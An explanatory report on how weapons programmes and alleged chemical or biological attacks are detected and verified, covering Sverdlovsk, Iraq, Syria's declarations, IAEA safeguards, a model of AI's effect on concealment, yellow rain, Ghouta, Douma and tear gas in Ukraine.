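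Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In April 1992, as president of Russia, he ordered an end to the biological weapons programme, and in May he told a newspaper that the KGB had admitted the military was responsible for the outbreak. His admission did not explain how the spores had spread. Meselson took a team to the city that June, and some of its members returned in 1993. They mapped where each victim had lived and worked, using gravestones, interviews with families and a list of the dead that officials had drawn up for compensation.

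Most of the victims had been in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cows had died in villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown along this line on 2 April, and several victims were reservists who had started a course inside the strip that day. Contaminated meat could not explain the strip, because it would have made people ill wherever they bought or ate it. In the autopsies, published in 1993, the worst damage was around the lungs, which showed that the victims had breathed the spores in. The team estimated that between a few milligrams and a gram of spores had been released.

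Russia has never let foreign inspectors into Compound 19, so explanations of the leak's cause rely on testimony. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, was not there at the time but later wrote that one shift had removed a clogged filter and the next had started the machinery without it.

### Iraq's nuclear and biological work

Under the ceasefire terms that the UN Security Council set on 3 April 1991, Iraq had to declare its unconventional weapons, but it did not disclose its secret uranium enrichment programme. In the following weeks an Iraqi defector described large magnets for separating uranium isotopes, and satellite photographs showed crews moving and burying large discs. On 28 June inspectors near Fallujah photographed a convoy carrying the equipment away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme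 on 7 July, 95 days after the Security Council set the terms. In September inspectors seized papers in Baghdad that described work on the bomb itself, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days.

Iraq copied the magnet plants that the United States had used to enrich uranium in the 1940s. Those plants had been enormous, and few analysts expected any country to copy them. The National Academies counts Iraq among the cases that American intelligence noticed early, because there was considerable evidence of a nuclear build-up during the 1980s. Intelligence did detect the programme, but it underestimated the programme's size. When the air war began in January 1991, the target list contained two nuclear sites, and inspectors later identified about twenty.

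The biological programme took much longer to uncover. Iraq first denied having one, and in August 1991 admitted only to some defensive research. A large plant at Al Hakam, in the desert south-west of Baghdad, supposedly made animal feed. The UN inspectors found no weapons, so they traced Iraq's purchases. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, mostly in 1988. Iraqi hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraqi officials could not explain the difference, and on 1 July 1995 they admitted that Iraq had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk.

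Iraq still denied having put biological agents into weapons. On 8 August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Within two weeks Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents, and led inspectors to a chicken farm where boxes held more than half a million pages of documents. Import records had led Iraq to make its main admission five weeks before Kamel left, though popular accounts often credit him with exposing the whole programme.

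Inspectors had access to Al Hakam for most of those four years, but knowing about the site did not help them much until they had evidence of what went on there.

### How soon inspectors are meant to notice

Iraq revealed in August 1995 that it had started a crash programme to build one nuclear bomb after invading Kuwait in August 1990. It planned to take highly enriched uranium from the fuel of its research reactors and finish the bomb by April 1991. The IAEA already knew about this fuel and was checking it about twice a year. Iraqi scientists meant to take the uranium between two visits, but the bombing of January 1991 stopped them.

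The IAEA has rules meant to prevent states from diverting nuclear material to weapons. They start from the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which a country could make its first nuclear weapon. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. An experienced state could make more than one weapon from it. The conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb if it had already built and tested the necessary equipment. The timeliness goal is the longest that a diversion of one significant quantity should go unnoticed.

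| Material | Conversion time | Traditional timeliness goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium in pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals determine how often inspectors visit. They visit a store of plutonium metal with a one-month goal about once a month, and rely on seals and cameras between visits. The IAEA aims for about a 90 per cent chance of catching a diversion. It can inspect used fuel less often if a state has accepted the Additional Protocol and the agency has found no sign of undeclared material there.

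Monthly inspections would not always detect the removal of plutonium metal before a state had made it into weapon parts. A state that removed the metal the day after an inspection would have about 30 days before the next one, and could finish the parts in 10. If it removed the metal on a random day, the average wait would be 15 days, which is also too long. The inspection goals therefore work mainly by making a state expect to be caught soon afterwards, while others can still act.

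They also apply only to material that inspectors know about. Monthly or yearly visits would not have found the magnets, because Iraq had not declared the buildings that held them.

### Missed programmes and a false alarm

Inspectors' discoveries after 1991 made American analysts readier to suspect the worst of Iraq. The inspectors left in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002, so new information was scarce. An American intelligence estimate of October 2002 concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and could have a weapon within the decade. One important piece of evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, but specialists at the Department of Energy correctly concluded that they were for artillery rockets.

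On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that three months of inspections in Iraq had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded 13 days later. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country with more than a thousand staff, reported in 2004 that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991 and that Iraq had made no concerted effort to restart it. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons in the summer of 1991 but kept poor records, so it could not prove they were gone. Hussein Kamel, a defector who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, told UN inspectors in 1995 that the weapons had been destroyed, but governments gave more weight to his information about what Iraq had hidden.

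Underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates like this one, according to a count by the Harvard researcher Alex Bollfrass. His comparison of Cold War estimates, published by Good Authority, found that American and British estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time, while West and East German ones were right half the time.

The National Academies reviewed the American record up to 2005 and found that in every known case the United States had learned of a nuclear weapons effort well before that country had a bomb. This fits Bollfrass's results if analysts are good at noticing a programme but worse at judging its pace. American intelligence identified China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou two years before China's first test in 1964, for example, but judged that it would not operate for another three years. The plant produced the uranium for that test. India's 1974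 test surprised American officials, although they had known for years that India could carry one out.

The known cases leave out any programme that nobody has found, and the detection record would look worse if it included biological programmes. The Soviet defector Vladimir Pasechnik surprised Western governments in 1989, even though they had suspected a Soviet germ programme for a decade.

Bollfrass found that estimates were less accurate for large, complex programmes and for those that imported much of their equipment. The import result is surprising, because foreign purchases exposed Libya's programme. Perhaps a shipment shows that a programme exists without showing how many other shipments got through. Estimates were more accurate where the IAEA inspected more strictly. A country's refusal to sign a particular commitment also hinted at which options its government wanted to keep.

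### Syria's declaration

The OPCW doubted Syria's account of its chemical weapons almost from the start. Syria came under the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 October 2013, after the sarin attack on Ghouta, and by the following year inspectors had begun listing gaps and contradictions in its declarations. The chemicals it handed over left the country in 2014 to be destroyed. By June 2024, when Bashar al-Assad was still in power, inspectors had opened 24 issues, of which 17 remained unresolved, according to the United Nations' *Syria’s Renewed Cooperation on Chemical Weapons File Bearing Positive Results*. The unresolved issues included undeclared research and large amounts of agent and munitions whose fate nobody had fully verified.

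The Assad government in Syria fell on 8 December 2024. In the OPCW's *Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025), Director-General Fernando Arias described 11 years of obstruction by the former government. The new government let inspectors in from March 2025. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme.

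Even with the government's help, the first undeclared munitions took another 14 months to find. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), dated 24 May, reports that during those months samples from rotting, buried barrels contained a chemical warfare agent, and later samples contained a second one. It also reports that 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after inspectors had been told about them, and that the Syrian army opened an investigation. Inspectors left the country on 17 March because of regional security threats and resumed their work in April.

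In May a team visited several undeclared sites on Syria's northern coast and in the centre of the country. It found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, as well as chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. UN Geneva (2026) reported that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Syria's representative to the OPCW put the number of munitions at more than 70 and said the finds included ingredients for sarin. Arias said on 27 May that the discovery confirmed his staff's reports since 2014 that the former government had withheld information and tried to mislead them, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*.

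The OPCW recognised within about a year that Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete, but took more than twelve years to find the weapons that proved it. Assad's refusal to cooperate caused most of that delay. After he fell, mines, damaged buildings, missing records and the large number of places to search delayed the discovery by another 17 months.

Syria amended its declaration in June 2026, adding a production facility, two storage facilities, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of chemical munitions in Syria for the first time since 2014. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* points out that the 42 bombs destroyed were unfilled and contained no sarin.

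Most of the old questions remain open. By May 2026 the list had grown to 26 issues, of which inspectors had resolved seven, the same number as in June 2024. The finds and the amended declaration had not changed that by August. Inspectors had visited just over 20 of the 100 or more additional locations in 14 months. At that pace, visiting the rest would take until about the end of 2030, though the work may speed up now that Syria has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) reported in November that inspectors had early that month identified more equipment probably connected with making or using chemical weapons.

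Russia's UN ambassador told the Security Council in September that Moscow, Assad's former ally, had "reasonable doubts" about the findings against Assad's government and accused the OPCW of dragging the process out, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). Those doubts are harder to sustain after May, since the munitions exist and Syria's own government has declared some of the material. A sceptic could still ask who hid particular items and when, which is a reason to preserve the sites and papers before destroying anything.

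South Africa is a useful comparison because its records survived. After it admitted in 1993 that it had built nuclear weapons, IAEA inspectors used the original logs to recalculate its enrichment plant's daily output and interviewed former staff. They could account for the highly enriched uranium to within 25 kilograms, about 5 per cent of the total. Even though the programme was small and the government was helping, one significant quantity remained uncertain. The inspectors concluded only that they had no evidence of anything missing, and Syria's inspectors may eventually have to settle for a similar conclusion.

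### The chance of staying hidden

In a simple model, outsiders have the same chance, h, of discovering a programme in each year that it runs. The probability that it stays hidden for t years is then (1 − h)^t. If h is 0.15, the chance of staying hidden is 44 per cent after five years (0.85^5) and 20 per cent after ten (0.85^10). The average time to discovery is 1/h, a little under seven years.

In practice h rises as a programme grows, because a reactor is easier to find than a few scientists with notebooks. Suppose h is 0.05 for the first five years, while a country does research, and 0.25 for the next five, while it builds and runs a plant. The programme then has a 77 per cent chance of staying hidden for the first five years and an 18 per cent chance of staying hidden for all ten. A constant h of 0.15 gives a similar ten-year figure, but a much lower chance that the programme is still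 secret after five years. Outside events also change h, which jumped in Iraq after the defeat of 1991 and in Syria when Assad fell.

Some governments are also better at hiding programmes than others. If half of all programmes have an h of 0.05 and half have 0.25, the average is still 0.15, but 33 per cent remain hidden after ten years, compared with 20 per cent if every programme had an h of 0.15. Nine in ten of those still hidden belong to the well-hidden half, and their average chance of discovery in the following year is only about 7 per cent. A long period without discoveries is therefore less reassuring than the simple formula suggests.

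Nobody has a good estimate of h, the chance that a hidden programme is discovered in a given year. Calculating it means dividing the number of discoveries by the total years that all programmes spent in hiding, including programmes that nobody has found. Even if that total were known, the estimate would be imprecise because there have been few discoveries. For example, four discoveries in 40 programme-years would give an h of 0.10. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of four runs from about 1 to 10, so h could be between 0.03 and 0.26, and the chance of staying hidden for ten years between 5 and 76 per cent.

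How long discovery takes also depends on who has to make it. British intelligence knew about the Soviet biological weapons programme from October 1989, but the public did not learn of it until 1992.

### How AI might change the odds

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models the contest between hiding nuclear programmes and finding them. AI could help a country design centrifuges and weapons with fewer experts, and make parts it would otherwise have to import. It could also help inspectors search satellite images and trade records. Allison and Herzog expect AI to improve concealment faster than detection, because companies improve general-purpose AI for commercial reasons, while governments tend to upgrade detection in bursts after a crisis.

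In one model, concealment starts with a score of 20 and detection with a score of 50. Concealment then rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, at a rate that depends on progress in AI and related technology. Detection rises in two steps to 59. When the scores are equal, a secret attempt to build a bomb has a roughly even chance of being detected. When concealment is far ahead, that chance falls to a minimum of 10 per cent. Attempts occur in the model once every 20 years on average.

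This attempt rate differs from h because it measures how often states try, not how soon outsiders discover them. Allison and Herzog support it partly by counting the clandestine efforts uncovered since 1991. They count four in 34 years, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, but two of these began before 1991. The other two give a rate of 0.06 a year.

They also test a large early investment in detection, which raises its score to 82 in three steps, and a version in which more states make an attempt once concealment is far ahead of detection. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

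| Doubling time of concealment technology | No change in policy | Large investment in detection | More states try | Investment, and more states try |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36 months | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection works well against slow or moderate progress but hardly at all against the fastest. When progress is fastest, they would put more effort into controlling the technology and reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

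That result follows largely from two of the model's assumptions. Concealment can reach a score of 120, while even the large investment raises detection only to 82. In the fastest case, concealment overtakes the improved detectors after about 17 months and never falls behind again. If physical limits held concealment below 82, the large investment would eventually put detection ahead, however fast concealment improved. There is some reason to expect such limits, since AI does not remove a reactor's heat or the need for tonnes of uranium. The scores are abstract, and the model is meant to structure thinking, not to forecast.

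One of the paper's sensitivity results also looks wrong. The paper reports that raising the detection floor from 10 to 15 per cent halves the expected number of undetected attempts in the fastest case. In its formula, that number is proportional to one minus the floor, so it should fall by only about 6 per cent, from 0.90 to 0.85 of the same quantity.

In the model, outsiders also have only one chance to detect each attempt, whereas a real programme has to stay hidden every year. If the minimum 10 per cent chance of detection applied each year, outsiders would discover 65 per cent of programmes within ten years, even if concealment stayed far ahead of detection throughout.

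## Proving that a prohibited weapon was used

A secret weapon becomes much harder to hide once someone uses it, because people fall ill and ask for help. But illness alone seldom proves what caused it, since burns, breathlessness and fever all have several possible causes. A soil sample also proves little if nobody can show where it came from.

Two international procedures can produce a finding on an alleged use: the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism and, in the CWC's 193 member states, OPCW fact-finding. Many of the rules investigators now follow are easiest to understand in light of an American accusation from 1981.

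### Yellow rain

In the late 1970s, Hmong refugees from the highlands of Laos reported that aircraft had sprayed their villages with a yellow substance that made people vomit, bleed and die. On 13 September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that his government had physical evidence. A laboratory had found trichothecenes, poisons that some moulds produce, on a leaf and stem from Cambodia. The United States accused Laos and Vietnam of using toxin weapons with Soviet support, and accused the Soviet Union of using chemical weapons in Afghanistan.

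The UN sent a team of experts, but none of the accused governments would let them in. The experts interviewed refugees in neighbouring countries and reported in December 1982, 15 months after Haig's speech. *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons* (Jakob, Kloth and Mergler, 2024) says they saw signs of "some sort of toxic chemical substance in some instances" but could not determine whether anyone had used chemical weapons.

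Later tests did not support the American evidence. British government scientists and the US Army's own laboratory could not find the toxins in the samples they tested. Under a microscope, the yellow spots turned out to be mostly pollen. American officials suggested that the attackers had mixed pollen into the weapon to make it easier to inhale. Matthew Meselson, the biologist who later investigated the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, argued more simply that the spots were bee droppings. The pollen grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them, and the region's giant honeybees defecate in mass flights that shower the ground with yellow spots. By 1987 he and other independent researchers had published a detailed case that yellow rain was natural. The US government has never withdrawn the accusation.

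Bee droppings explain the spots, but not every death that the refugees described, and Laotian forces did attack the Hmong with conventional weapons. The accusation failed because the samples could not support it. Most had passed through several hands before they reached a scientist, and there were few comparison samples from places where nobody had reported an attack. Haig had also announced the result before a second laboratory had confirmed it.

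### Starting an investigation

The Soviet Union and its allies voted against the first UN resolutions on investigating alleged uses of prohibited weapons, in 1980 and 1982. After Iraq's gas attacks on Iran, the General Assembly adopted the permanent Secretary-General's Mechanism in 1987 without a vote. A group of experts wrote its working rules in the United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (1989).

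Any UN member state can ask for an investigation, whether or not it was the victim. Its request should give the place and time of the alleged attack, the weather, the type of weapon, the number of casualties and their symptoms. For a possible biological attack, a later version of the form in UNODA's *Appendices to the Secretary General's Mechanism* also includes a question about what first aroused suspicion, such as an outbreak of a disease that does not normally occur in the area.

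The Secretary-General should decide within 24 hours whether to investigate, and a team should leave within another 48 hours. He can refuse if the information is too limited, too much time has passed or he cannot get the team in safely. In the last case, the team can try to work from a neighbouring country. The Security Council cannot veto his decision. In November 2024, the roster from which he draws a team listed more than 630 experts and 92 laboratories.

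The Secretary-General cannot force a country to let the team in. This made little difference in 1992, because Mozambique asked for an investigation on its own territory and Armenia asked for one to clear itself of an accusation by Azerbaijan. The Mozambique team reached no firm conclusion, and the Armenia team found no evidence of chemical weapons. Nobody used the Mechanism again for two decades.

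UN investigators reached Syria in 2013 150 days after their mission was set up, although the guidelines allow two days for this step. On 20 March the Syrian government asked the UN to investigate an attack the day before at Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo, which it blamed on rebels. Britain and France asked the UN to examine other alleged attacks, which the rebels blamed on the government. The Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, set up a mission on 21 March, well within the time limit for doing so. An advance party flew to Cyprus on 7 April and waited there for five weeks. According to the Stimson Center's *Investigating the use of Chemical Weapons in Syria*, the delay arose because Syria wanted the mission to examine only Khan al-Asal, while the UN insisted on pursuing every credible claim. The two sides exchanged letters of agreement on 13 and 14 August, and the team reached Damascus on 18 August.

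### Samples, patients and witnesses

The rules for collecting evidence are meant to let a hostile government check every step. Investigators give most weight to samples they collected themselves and never let out of their sight. They number each sample, seal it, keep it cold and record where and when they took it. They also collect clean soil or water from nearby, so a laboratory can tell a weapon's residue from what was already there.

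The 1989 guidelines call for three sets of samples. Each set contains suspect samples, clean samples that look the same, and labelled clean material for calibrating the instruments. The laboratory does not know which of the unlabelled samples are suspect. Two laboratories analyse their sets separately. A third analyses its set only if the first two disagree or their results are unclear.

The extra laboratory mainly protects against false alarms. Suppose a laboratory wrongly reports a nerve agent in 2 per cent of clean samples. If two laboratories' errors are independent, both will wrongly report one in only 0.04 per cent of clean samples (0.02 × 0.02). This calculation does not hold if someone contaminated the sample before it was divided, because both laboratories would then correctly detect the planted chemical. The seals and handover receipts are meant to rule that out.

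Interviewers ask witnesses what they saw, heard and smelled, and in what order people fell ill. They should avoid leading questions. Doctors examine survivors and compare their findings with hospital records. This evidence can link a chemical in the soil to the people who fell ill, which a soil test alone cannot do. It can also date the attack and show investigators where to look for fragments.

The final report should describe the evidence, how the team obtained it, and how far it supports the allegation. Any team member can have a dissenting opinion recorded in the report.

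### Ghouta

The UN team had been in Damascus for three days, preparing to visit Khan al-Asal and two other places, when rockets hit the Ghouta suburbs early on 21 August 2013. Dozens of governments asked for an investigation, and Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told the team to go to Ghouta first. The Syrian government agreed on 25 August. The UN made separate arrangements with the rebels who held the area, and both sides stopped fighting for five hours a day.

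The inspectors visited the suburb of Moadamiyah for two hours on 26 August, when a sniper fired on their convoy. They spent another five and a half hours in Zamalka and Ein Tarma on 28 and 29 August. They got so much done in seven and a half hours because they had prepared by telephone and through intermediaries. Local doctors gathered 80 survivors who met the team's criteria, and a rebel leader took responsibility for keeping the team safe and controlling the crowds.

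The team examined 36 of these survivors (United Nations, 2013). Among them, 78 per cent had lost consciousness and 61 per cent had been short of breath. Only 14 per cent still had constricted pupils, a typical sign of nerve agent poisoning, but five to seven days had passed and almost all the patients had received atropine, which can widen the pupils. Local medical staff drew blood from 34 people while inspectors watched. One laboratory found signs of sarin exposure in 29 of the blood samples and another found them in 31. Fourteen of the 15 urine samples were also positive.

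These percentages show that people who appeared to have nerve agent poisoning had been exposed to a nerve agent. They do not show how many residents of Ghouta breathed sarin, because the team had asked for people with severe symptoms or clear memories of the attack.

The team also took 30 samples of soil, metal, cloth and other material. In the 17 samples from Zamalka and Ein Tarma, one laboratory found sarin every time. The other found it in ten, and found only related chemicals, such as breakdown products, in the remaining seven. Neither laboratory found sarin in any of the 13 samples from Moadamiyah. At least one laboratory found related chemicals in five of them, but both did in only one. The conclusion that sarin was used in Moadamiyah therefore depended mainly on the blood tests, which were positive for at least 14 of the 15 people tested there.

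An inspector kept the samples in sight or under seal until the team handed them to OPCW laboratory staff at Rotterdam airport on 31 August, with Syrian representatives watching. Before sending the samples to two outside laboratories, the OPCW laboratory added two soil samples of its own, one clean and one containing a harmless marker chemical. Both outside laboratories found the marker and reported nothing in the clean soil.

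The team acknowledged that many people had walked through the sites and that fragments had clearly been moved. While the inspectors were working, people arrived carrying other suspected munitions. Someone could have planted a contaminated fragment, but getting sarin into the blood of some thirty people would have been far harder. The team found "clear and convincing evidence" that surface-to-surface rockets had carried sarin to all three places.

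Ban published the report on 16 September, 26 days after the attack. The inspectors could work quickly because they were already in the city and foreign pressure on Syria was intense.

### Allegations that went cold

Ghouta was one of 16 alleged attacks that governments reported to the UN between March and August 2013. The final report, in the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013), shows that the evidence was much weaker elsewhere. The UN team set aside nine allegations for lack of sufficient or credible information, including one from Homs in December 2012 that an American consul had described in a secret cable. It investigated the other seven and concluded that chemical weapons had been used in five.

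The UN team never reached Khan al-Asal, which it had originally come to investigate, because the fighting was too dangerous. Samples taken from the ground six months after the attack would have been almost useless as evidence. Russia offered an analysis showing traces of sarin in samples that Russian investigators had collected. The UN team read the analysis but did not rely on it, because it could not confirm how the Russians had collected and transported the samples. The Syrian government had taken blood from victims soon after the attack. The UN team drew fresh blood from two survivors to check by DNA that the stored samples came from the same people, but the government could not find the stored samples.

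The remaining evidence was the pattern of illness. Five hospitals had treated people who fell ill suddenly on the same morning, with symptoms of poisoning by organophosphates, a chemical family that includes sarin and many pesticides. No government had suggested another cause. The team concluded that this was enough to show that chemical weapons had been used, although it had no munition and no positive laboratory sample of its own.

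The team did not visit the site at Saraqeb, in the north-west, either, and it set aside positive French samples for the same reason as the Russian ones. But a woman injured there on 29 April had died on the way to hospital in Turkey. UN inspectors watched Turkish doctors perform an autopsy about two months later, and most of her organs showed signs of sarin.

The state of the evidence depends on which chemical was used as well as how much time has passed. Sarin evaporates quickly and reacts with water to form isopropyl methylphosphonic acid, which is strong evidence of sarin. That compound slowly breaks down into methylphosphonic acid, which several other nerve agents also leave behind. A sample taken late may therefore show that a nerve agent was used but not which one. Sarin also binds to proteins in the blood, where laboratories can detect it for several weeks.

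Chlorine use is much harder to prove. The gas soon disperses, and it reacts with other substances to form chlorides, which are common in soil, tap water and the human body. Investigators have to look for less common compounds that chlorine forms with materials such as wood, and then work out whether bleach could have produced them.

### Douma

Syria joined the CWC in October 2013, so the OPCW was responsible for responding to reports of chlorine attacks there in April 2014. Its director-general set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether someone had used toxic chemicals as weapons in Syria. The mission had no standing right of inspection, and its teams needed Syria's consent and safe passage. In May 2014 armed men attacked a team on its way to the village of Kafr Zita, and investigators afterwards worked largely from interviews outside the country. They concluded "with a high degree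 of confidence" that chlorine had been used as a weapon in three villages. By the end of 2015 the mission's reports mentioned 116 alleged incidents, and investigators had confidently established exposure to a chemical in 23.

On 7 April 2018, as government forces were retaking the Damascus suburb of Douma from rebels, videos appeared showing bodies in an apartment building. Bellingcat's *The OPCW FFM's Report on the April 7th 2018 Douma Chemical Attack* (2019) counts at least 34 bodies there. Medical workers put the total dead at more than 40, according to the Inquirer's *Chemical weapons watchdog says chlorine was used in Douma attack* (2019). Syria and Russia denied any chemical attack and accused rescue workers of staging the scene.

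By the time the OPCW team reached Damascus a week after the attack, the Syrian government and Russian military police controlled Douma. UN security staff who went ahead on 18 April came under fire. The inspectors first entered an attack site on 21 April, after the dead had been buried.

| Step | Ghouta, 2013 | Douma, 2018–19 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors first reach a site | day 5 | day 14 |
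| First report | day 26 | day 90 |
| Final report | day 114 | day 328 |

Late entry accounts for only nine days of the difference in the final reports. It affected the evidence more, because the team had no autopsies and no samples from the bodies. The team spent months on other evidence instead. This included witness interviews and toxicological and ballistic analyses, according to Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW Issues Fact-Finding Mission Report on Chemical Weapons Use Allegation in Douma* (2019).

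The final report, of 1 March 2019, found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. The chemical was probably molecular chlorine gas, according to DW's *OPCW confirms chemical attack in Syria* (2019). The mission found no nerve agent, although some parties had alleged one. It identified two yellow gas cylinders as the likely source, one on the roof of the apartment building and the other on a bed in a nearby house. The mission did not name a culprit because its mandate did not include assigning blame.

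Two OPCW employees had objected while the work was under way, and documents supporting them began to leak in May 2019. Ian Henderson, an engineer who had inspected the cylinders, compared their damage with that of the surrounding concrete. He concluded that the cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had helped to draft the first report, complained in an email of 22 June 2018 that managers had rewritten the draft so heavily that it misrepresented the facts. He objected in particular to a claim that there was enough evidence to say that chlorine had probably come from the cylinders.

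An unpublished draft from that month, the OPCW's *Report on the Progress of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2018), was presented as the mission's "findings and conclusions". The version published on 6 July was an interim report that listed chlorinated compounds in the samples and left their interpretation for later. Whelan's complaint evidently had some effect on the interim report, but the final report returned to a conclusion he rejected.

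The toxicologists' advice was at least as awkward for the OPCW. According to leaked minutes of a meeting on 6 June 2018, they saw no correlation between the symptoms and chlorine exposure. The videos showed people foaming heavily at the mouth who had apparently collapsed close together. Chlorine has a strong smell and usually kills slowly, so people would normally try to escape. In its final report, the mission described signs of exposure to an irritant or toxic substance, but stated that without samples from the bodies it could not link the symptoms precisely to a particular chemical. Press coverage of the main finding mostly left out this significant concession.

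The OPCW replied in February 2020, after an inquiry into the leaks. Its director-general, Fernando Arias, said that Henderson had not been a member of the Fact-Finding Mission and that Whelan had left the organisation in August 2018, before much of the analysis. He said their views were not backed by evidence, and he stood by the report. Henderson rejected this account of his role because he had worked with the team in Douma. Whatever his formal status, the reply did not address his measurements. The date of Whelan's departure is relevant, though, because the outside engineers' calculations and many of the later laboratory results came after it.

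Outside critics also attacked the method. *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* objects that the mission considered no competing explanation and merged all the witness statements into one account, so readers could not see where the witnesses disagreed. It also asks why the mission interviewed new witnesses in October 2018, six months after the first interviews, and how it found them. The criticism of the merged testimony is fair, because contradictions between witnesses are one of the few signs by which an outsider could detect a staged event.

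Between January 2021 and December 2022, a second OPCW team re-examined the evidence, and it later blamed the Syrian government for the attack. The team addressed why so many people had failed to escape. According to UN News' *'Reasonable grounds' to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*, some residents were sheltering from air strikes in the basement, and the gas, which is heavier than air, sank towards them. Others knew that chlorine sinks and climbed the stairs, which took them closer to the cylinder on the roof. Chlorine can also kill within minutes at very high concentrations.

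The chlorine finding is better supported than the theory that someone staged the scene, which would require dozens of bodies, suitable chemical traces and damage that misled several independent engineers. It is still much less secure than the Ghouta finding, for which inspectors had blood samples from survivors. The OPCW also made the dispute needlessly worse. Under the Secretary-General's guidelines, Whelan and Henderson could have put their objections in the report, alongside the majority's answer. The published Douma report contains no dissent, so the public first learned of the objections through leaks.

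### Ukraine

Since the full-scale Russian invasion of 2022, Ukraine has repeatedly accused Russian forces of dropping tear gas grenades into its trenches. The CWC allows police to use tear gas but bans its use as a method of warfare. Soldiers who run out of a trench to escape the gas risk being shot.

Ukraine asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit, in which experts help a member state examine evidence on its own territory. The first published case concerned an incident on 20 September 2024 near the village of Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region. The Ukrainian authorities gave the OPCW team a grenade shell and two soil samples from a trench. Because the team had not collected the samples itself, it interviewed witnesses and reviewed Ukrainian records of how the samples had been handled. Two laboratories separately identified CS, the most common tear gas, in the shell and the soil.

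The OPCW published these results on 18 November 2024, 59 days after the incident. The Ghouta report took about half as long, and the final report on Douma took more than five times as long. Ukraine wanted the visit and controlled the ground, and CS lasts much longer in soil than chlorine gas. Later OPCW reports, beginning with one in February 2025, identified CS in samples from other incidents near the front.

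The OPCW named no perpetrator because technical assistance visits are limited to the help that the member state requests, and these visits did not investigate who was responsible. The samples alone could not have identified the user either. They show that CS was in a Ukrainian trench, and the grenade is a good indication of how it got there, but Russia denies using such weapons and has made similar accusations against Ukraine. Investigators would need evidence such as drone footage, intercepted orders or the origin of the grenade.

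### Challenge inspections

In principle, the CWC offers a much stronger tool than any of these, the challenge inspection, but no state has ever requested one. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) lists challenge inspections among the treaty's verification procedures, alongside routine visits to declared sites and investigations of alleged use. Any member state can demand a short-notice inspection of any place in another member state, declared or not, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

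A government that requests an inspection has to name a place and explain its suspicion, which may expose an informant or a satellite's capabilities. It also has to be right about the place. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to let them inside the perimeter. That can give it five days, which is enough time to drive away a few truckloads of shells, but not to dismantle a factory or remove every trace of what it made. If the inspectors then found nothing, the accused government would claim that it had been cleared.

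Requesting a challenge inspection also carries political risks. If the Council considers the request abusive, it can make the requesting state pay for the inspection. The accused state can also demand an inspection in return. Governments can take less confrontational steps instead, such as asking questions privately or requesting clarification through the OPCW. The longer states go without using challenge inspections, the more hostile the first request will look.

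Syria was an obvious candidate for a challenge inspection because OPCW staff had doubted its declaration since 2014. Member states chose to keep questioning the government instead, and the munitions stayed hidden until 2026. A challenge inspection might have found some of them earlier, but only if the country requesting it had known which of more than a hundred possible locations to name. Inspectors would also have needed safe passage through a civil war.

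### What biological cases lack

Investigators of a suspected germ attack would lack most of the advantages that the Ghouta team had. Sarin does not occur in nature, so finding it in a street is strong evidence that someone made it. Bacteria, viruses and biological toxins do occur in nature, so investigators who find anthrax in a patient still have to determine whether the patient was attacked, handled an infected animal or lived downwind of a laboratory accident.

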